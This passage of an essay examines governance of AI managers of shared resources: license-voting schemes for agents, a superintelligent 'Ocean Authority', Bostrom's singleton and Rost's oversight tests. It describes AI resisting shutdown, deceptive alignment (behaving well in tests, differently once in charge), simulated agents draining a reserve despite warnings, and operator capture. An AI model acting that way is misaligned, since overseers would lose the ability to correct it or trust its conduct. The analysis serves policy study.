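The agent may run if it meets a separate safety standard, its support reaches a minimum, and that support exceeds the opposition by a set margin. More net support gives it more computing power, up to a limit that support cannot raise. The chips enforce the result because they need a signed license that expires at the end of the period.

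The proposal's best feature is that the agent would stop when its license expired unless enough people renewed it. Robodebt, by contrast, continued until somebody managed to stop it.

The voting formula, however, gives small minorities little protection. Suppose an agent divides an aquifer among 100 farms and takes all the water from five of them to give the other 95 more. If each of the 95 spends 1 unit in support, their combined support counts as 95², or 9,025. The five would have to spend 361 units each to match it. The agent can also easily stay in power by favoring just enough farms to renew its license. Chandra and colleagues describe the agent's manipulation of voters as the main unsolved problem.

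Wealth can still matter. In the example with five supporters, the lone opponent could match them by spending 100 units. Giving everyone the same amount of currency would prevent that, as long as people could not buy it from one another. A fishing company could also spread its spending among its crew. If ten people spend 3.6 units each, their combined strength is 360, ten times what one person gets for the same 36 units. Chandra and colleagues leave preventing such collusion to other systems.

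Limiting computing power is also a poor way to control an agent that does this kind of work. Dividing water among 100 farms takes very little computation, so halving the agent's computing power might not change a single farmer's share. Stopping the agent would leave the farms without an allocation unless they had a backup rule. Chandra and colleagues limit their proposal to agents whose harm is reversible and grows with the computing power they use. The first condition could rule out an agent that might empty an aquifer or destroy a fish stock.

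A vote to halt the agent is a consequence in Bovens's sense, but the farmer would not learn from it why the program cut their share. Chandra and colleagues would also require companies to post a bond against harm, but would cap the liability of those that stay within the authorized limits. Under that cap, a farmer whose orchard died might recover less than it was worth. The proposal seems better suited to an agent that a cooperative hires to bargain with its neighbors, since the members could let its license lapse and go back to negotiating themselves.

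## A superintelligent manager of shared resources

The boldest proposals would put a single superintelligence in charge of problems that the users of a shared resource cannot solve among themselves. Supporters argue that a manager with no rivals has no reason to overuse anything, and that a manager more capable than any human institution would make fewer mistakes. Critics doubt that people could tell when the superintelligence was wrong, or could stop it.

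Economists have long made a milder version of this case. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues trace their benchmark planner to a 1955 paper by Anthony Scott about a fishery with one owner. In the lake with five users, someone who takes 10 extra tons bears only a fifth of the later losses, so it takes five months for their share to cancel the gain. A sole owner bears all the losses, which cancel the gain after one month.

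### A thousand fish farms

The blogger Scott Alexander gave the argument its best-known form in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is his name for competition that leaves everyone worse off even though they can all see it happening. One of his examples, which also appears in Slate Star Codex's *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm earns $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month.

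If *k* farms have no filter, each of them earns 1,000 − *k* dollars, and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *k*:

| Farms without a filter | Earnings with a filter | Earnings without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

Disconnecting a filter saves its owner $300 and costs them $1, so each farm gains $299 by doing it, no matter how many others already have. The other farms lose $999 between them. Once more than 300 farms have disconnected their filters, even those farms earn less than the $700 that every farm earned at the start. Dividing the lake into private plots would not help, because the waste drifts across the boundaries.

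Alexander's solution in the older essay is for one farmer to declare himself King of the Lake and force everyone to use a filter. This job takes very little intelligence. An inspector could do it by checking every filter and fining each offender $300 a month, which is more than a farmer gains by not using one. The story therefore supports having an enforcer, but gives no reason for it to be superintelligent.

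### The Gardener and the singleton

Alexander goes further because kings have rivals too. If one lake's king requires filters and another's doesn't, fish from the second lake can sell for less. Even a ruler with complete control of one country would face foreign armies, companies and diseases. Alexander concludes that people need "a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values", and he thinks a superintelligence could do the job. He also expects these traps to get worse, because limits on technology are part of what holds them back. Fishing fits this claim because crews have been limited by how well they can find fish, and AI now helps them search.

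The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, had already called this kind of arrangement a singleton. He defined it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It might enforce only a few background rules and leave everything else to many different people and groups. Bostrom argued that any singleton could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races or a race to use up the resources of space.

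Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) write in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that if new technology makes a catastrophic failure of coordination more likely, the world might prefer a path that gives one actor enough power to step in. They also suggest less drastic measures, such as improving existing global institutions.

A ruler without rivals also has nobody outside to correct it. Bostrom points out that when one country ruins its economy, its people can leave, other countries can overtake it, and reformers can copy what works elsewhere. None of this would help under a bad singleton, and surveillance could make its rule permanent. Similarly, countries that manage their fish differently can learn from each other's failures, but a single manager that used one mistaken harvest rule in every ocean would leave no healthy stock for comparison.

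### Escapes that need no ruler

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a post by Artir on the blog Nintil, replies that people escape such traps all the time. Most people care at least a little about others, and most real dilemmas repeat, so someone who cheats can lose other people's cooperation later.

Facing the same choice every month can strongly discourage cheating. Suppose the fish farmers agree that if anyone disconnects a filter, they all will. A cheat then earns $999 for one month and nothing afterward, instead of $700 every month. Cheating pays only for a farmer who values a dollar next month at less than about 30 cents today.

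Nintil also proposes a court-enforced contract that takes effect only if all 1,000 farms sign it. A farm that signs can expect $700 a month, while a farm that refuses gets nothing because nobody will filter. As in the aquifer deal, one farm could refuse to sign unless the others paid it. Here it could demand almost $700 a month from each of them and take nearly all the profit from the lake. If the contract needed only 990 signatures, every farm would want to be one of the ten that stayed out.

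This reply is weakest for resources that are global, that people use anonymously, or that one user can ruin in a single visit. The contract needs a court to enforce it, and no court can compel a country to sign a fishing treaty. The threat to retaliate works only if people notice cheating, but one missing filter costs each of the other farms $1 out of $700, which they could easily mistake for an ordinary bad month. And a fleet that can strip an undersea mountain of slow-growing fish in one season, then leave for good, loses nothing if nobody there cooperates with it again. Artir accepts that some dangers, such as nuclear or biological terrorism, could require global institutions, and does not try to solve the problem of a hostile superintelligence.

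In his older essay, Alexander answers the optimists with evidence from real fisheries, mainly northern cod. He argues that strict government quotas could have saved the cod if people had not resisted regulation. But Canada did have quotas. Its scientists overestimated the stock, and when they corrected their estimates, ministers set the limit well above what the scientists advised. The cod collapsed even though the government had the legal power to protect them, so the case is at least as much a warning about managers as about competition.

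Not every international fishery needs a ruler, either. The southern bluefin tuna commission has eight members and no authority above them, and its stock has grown under catch limits they agreed on. Eight members who know each other are easier to govern than thousands of untracked boats, but governments should try better monitoring and enforcement long before they turn to a Gardener.

### An ocean authority with a limited job

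A superintelligence could also have a much narrower job than Alexander's Gardener. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost (2026) asks whether such an arrangement could meet the standards people apply to central banks and other powerful unelected bodies. Rost, who directs an organization that studies the governance of advanced AI, does not propose building such a system.

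Imagine an Ocean Authority that sets and divides the catch of every stock on the high seas. It would count as what Rost calls "bounded superintelligent authority" if it met five conditions:

1. It is far more capable than any person or human institution at a broad range of governing tasks, and has a defined role alongside governments.
2. A constitution limits it to a stated area, here fishing on the high seas.
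3. Countries keep full authority over everything else, including their coastal waters.
4. Human institutions can restrict, suspend, replace or dissolve it.
5. Its mandate ends at regular intervals unless they renew it.

Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. The arrangement then faces six tests, each of which Rost first tries on a human institution or, in one case, a simple program:

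| Test | Question about the Ocean Authority | Existing example | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens understand and accept its reasons? | A secret program that scores defendants for US judges | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can a human body question and penalize it? | Central banks | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators, who had a six-month limit | Failure that technical progress might fix |
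| Non-domination | Can people contest its decisions effectively? | The European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what countries cannot do themselves? | National parliaments' right to object to draft EU laws | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Can fishing continue safely if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better design might fix |

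A structural failure comes from the gap in ability itself, so it would appear however engineers built the system.

On legitimacy, Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw all of it. The sentencing program had the first, milder problem, because its developer kept it secret. Better tools for inspecting AI might solve that problem for the Ocean Authority. But if the Authority's advantage comes from thinking in ways that no human can, inspecting it will not give a fishing town reasons it can weigh.

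The idea of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if somebody could interfere in their lives at will, even if that never happens. An Ocean Authority that always treated a village kindly would still dominate the village if it could close the fishery tomorrow and nobody could effectively object. A defender could reply that many villages are already at the mercy of foreign fleets and would be better off under a fair authority. That may be true, but a government can restrain a foreign fleet, and Rost doubts that anyone could restrain the authority.

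The authority's job would also tend to grow. Governments might keep voting to give it more work because it did the first job well. In a crisis, it might act outside its mandate and get approval afterward. And the job has no clear boundary, since fish on the high seas may spawn near the coast, where they depend on clean rivers and on how farmers use fertilizer. Rost suggests limits that are hard to amend, crisis rules agreed in advance, and an independent body to settle boundary disputes. Objections alone may not be enough to stop the authority from expanding. The European Commission withdrew a draft EU law in 2012 after twelve national parliaments objected, but it said it did so because the law lacked political support, and it could legally have continued.

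A system with a single manager is not resilient, because that manager is a single point of failure. Rost notes that several superintelligences checking each other might help, although systems trained on the same catch records could all make the same mistake.

### Why the checks fail together

A central bank can be secretive about its reasoning and still have to answer to a legislature. Legislators can see whether prices are rising, their staff economists can question the bank's explanation, and politicians can eventually appoint someone else to run the bank. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work.

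Rost argues that the checks on the Ocean Authority all depend on people being able to judge its work independently. If scientists cannot work out why it closed a fishery, ministers cannot tell a good explanation from a bad one, citizens do not know whether to contest the closure, and nobody knows whether the Authority deserves a penalty.

If each of three checks misses a serious mistake one time in five, and they fail independently, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If they always fail together because they share a weakness, all three will miss it 20% of the time, and adding a fourth check with the same weakness would not help.

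Rost considers the objection that a framework built from democratic theory was bound to reject such a machine, and answers that human institutions get mixed results on the same tests. But the conclusion is still partly a matter of definition, because Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" at the point where it stops oversight from working. A given system may or may not reach that point in a given job. People can often check an answer that they could never have found. For example, they could run their own survey to test the authority's claim that a stock contains two million fish. They would have much more trouble testing a claim that closing one fishery now will prevent another from collapsing in ten years.

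### Judging the authority by its results

The best defense of the Ocean Authority is that it might work. If stocks recovered and fishing towns prospered, abolishing it just because nobody could follow its reasoning would seem perverse. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. Fishers have good reason to avoid overfishing, so on this view they need to judge only the authority's record.

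Rost takes this defense seriously but answers that people need their own standard of success and a way to see whether the authority meets it. A far more capable system changes the sea they would judge it by, so nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. It can also anticipate and influence the figures they use. If only the system can tell whether those figures still measure what people care about, as may be the case, they would have to rely on its assessment of its own performance.

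Fisheries offer a better chance of escaping this circle than most fields do. An independent agency could count fish without understanding the authority's plans. Governments could also take a set of similar stocks, randomly assign half to the authority, and manage the rest themselves. The comparison would be slow for a fish that matures as late as southern bluefin, and imperfect because boats that the authority turned away could move to the other stocks. But it would provide evidence independent of the authority. Rost also suggests restricting such systems to areas where people can judge the results.

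No survey could show that the Ocean Authority had divided the tuna catch correctly. Even if it knew exactly how many jobs would be lost under each division, Indonesia and Japan could still reasonably disagree about which division was fair. The political philosopher David Estlund, whom Rost cites, warns against assuming that an expert is entitled to be the boss. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) likewise argues that being better at detecting errors does not give an AI the right to decide which errors count.

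Whether people accept the authority also affects whether it works. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that decisions without understandable reasons look arbitrary even when they are correct. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that people who no longer accept an arrangement resist it or find ways around it. A skipper who considers a quota arbitrary has less reason to report the catch honestly, and dishonest reports would give the authority worse data for setting the next quota.

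### The wrong goal, and people who adapt

A single manager can still destroy a resource if it has the wrong goal. For example, if a fish stock of 1,000 tonnes grows by 5% a year and the fish sell for $2,000 a tonne, catching only the yearly growth earns $100,000 a year indefinitely. Catching everything at once earns $2 million, which would bring in $160,000 a year at 8% interest. Leaving aside fishing costs and any fall in the price, a manager that maximized income would take every fish, as would the economists' sole owner. Greater intelligence would not prevent this, because taking every fish is the correct way to achieve the manager's goal.

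Adding the survival of the stock to the goal would fix this example. But Trivedi and colleagues argue that a system with the right values in its instructions can still do harm, because people react to it. Standard training treats the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* as fixed. Once the system is in use, people adjust to its behavior, so this probability also depends on the system's policy.

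For example, the Ocean Authority might learn from old records that boats over 24 meters long do most of the damage to a spawning ground, and ban them. Companies could then build boats 23.9 meters long with bigger engines and holds, and the records would no longer describe the fleet. Trivedi and colleagues call this self-undermining, because the more heavily a system relies on a pattern, the more other people gain by changing it.

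A superintelligence might well predict reactions like the shorter boats. Some AI researchers do account for reactions. Koster and colleagues, for example, trained their planner on imitation players who responded to its offers. The authority would have more trouble with fishing companies that used their own capable AI, because they could change their methods as quickly as it changed its rules.

### Keeping to limits and accepting shutdown

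A machine able to run the world's fisheries might also be able to stop people from switching it off. Rost describes three ways around this and finds a problem with each:

- The system might sincerely value accepting correction, but that requires already knowing how to give it the right values.
- Its design might make resistance impossible, but nobody has shown how to do this for a system that capable.
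- It might not be capable enough to resist, but that contradicts the reason for appointing it.

Rost also leaves open the possibility that the system would decide to accept correction because people's trust helped it govern. It might then stop accepting correction once it no longer needed their trust.

The contradiction in the last item applies only to a system with broad abilities. A program that was superhuman at managing fish but poor at everything else could be very useful and still easy to switch off. It would not meet Rost's definition, which may be a good reason for a fishery to prefer it.

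Recent experiments give some idea of how current models treat limits and rules, though in much simpler settings. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warned their agents against draining the energy reserve, but when it refilled too slowly, the agents emptied it in nearly every run. In Rehm's simulated fishery, a reminder of due process made agents less willing to expel a member, but a false official correction led one model to vote for an expulsion almost every time.

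These results are weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. A stronger system should plan better and be harder to fool. However, it could behave well in tests and differently once it was in charge, which AI safety researchers call deceptive alignment. A more capable system would also be better at hiding this.

Even a high rate of compliance might not be enough. If the Ocean Authority made 10,000 decisions a year and kept within its limits in 99.9% of them, it would still exceed those limits about ten times. People could tolerate that if they could reverse each decision in time, but not if one of the ten wiped out a fish stock.

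### Who controls the manager

A machine that always accepted correction would pose a different risk, because whoever could correct it would control the world's fish. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* warns that this power would go to the system's developers and operators, since the people governed by the system could not audit its judgments.

Suppose the authority divides 10 million tonnes a year among 50 countries, and someone with access secretly moves 1% of the total to one country's fleet. That fleet gains 100,000 tonnes a year, while the other 49 countries lose about 2,000 tonnes each, or roughly 1% of an average quota. The loss would be easy to pass off as an adjustment for the state of the stocks. Members of the tuna commission could catch such a change by running the formula themselves, but nobody could recalculate the decisions of a system they did not understand. Several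 governments could insist on approving every update, but this might delay an urgent repair.

Good intentions do little to make total control safe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that some people who fear an AI with total control want similar control for their own values. He reads Alexander as willing to risk another Stalin, a danger that Alexander himself associates with perfect central coordination. Carlsmith doesn't reject every use of power, but he argues that people who seek it for good ends deserve the same suspicion as others who seek it.

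### When users cannot afford to switch it off

Fishers have some influence over the people who govern them because others need their labor and their catch reports. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a future in which people stay wealthy through investments or government payments but lose economic influence as AI systems make more of the decisions. A fishing town could receive a good income from automated boats and have no say in where the boats fished. Something similar could happen on a smaller scale in the Philippine irrigation federation, where the societies rebuild a shared dam every year. If machines rebuilt it, the upstream societies would no longer need their downstream neighbors' work and would have one less reason to let water through.

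People would also lose skills. Trivedi and colleagues give the example of radiologists who come to rely on AI and get worse at spotting what it misses. The tuna scientists work with the data every year, which is how they noticed that their catch rates looked wrong. After twenty years of an Ocean Authority, few people might be able to recognize a suspicious catch rate.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that societies could eventually become unable to remove AI from essential systems without risking collapse. The prospect of a much smaller loss could be enough to keep a bad manager in place. Suppose the Ocean Authority supports a catch of 100 units a year. If countries switched it off, they would have to fish cautiously at 70 units a year for five years while they restarted surveys and trained scientists, before returning to 100. They would lose 150 units in total. Over twenty years,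 shutdown would be worthwhile only if the authority was losing them more than 7.5 units a year, so whoever controlled it could take almost 7.5 units a year without giving countries a reason to shut it down.

If the countries had kept their own surveys going and had a tested harvest rule ready, they might lose only 10 units a year for two years, and shutdown would be worthwhile if the authority was causing them to lose more than 1 unit a year. The surveys would cost money every year and would look wasteful as long as the authority performed well. But without them, countries might renew its mandate only because they would lose too much by refusing.

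*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that predictions of gradual disempowerment assume people never challenge the systems that govern them. Balinese farmers challenged the government's planting schedule, and they could go back to their own because the subaks had never stopped meeting. Governments could similarly preserve their ability to take back control by switching the Ocean Authority off one season in five and setting the catch themselves.
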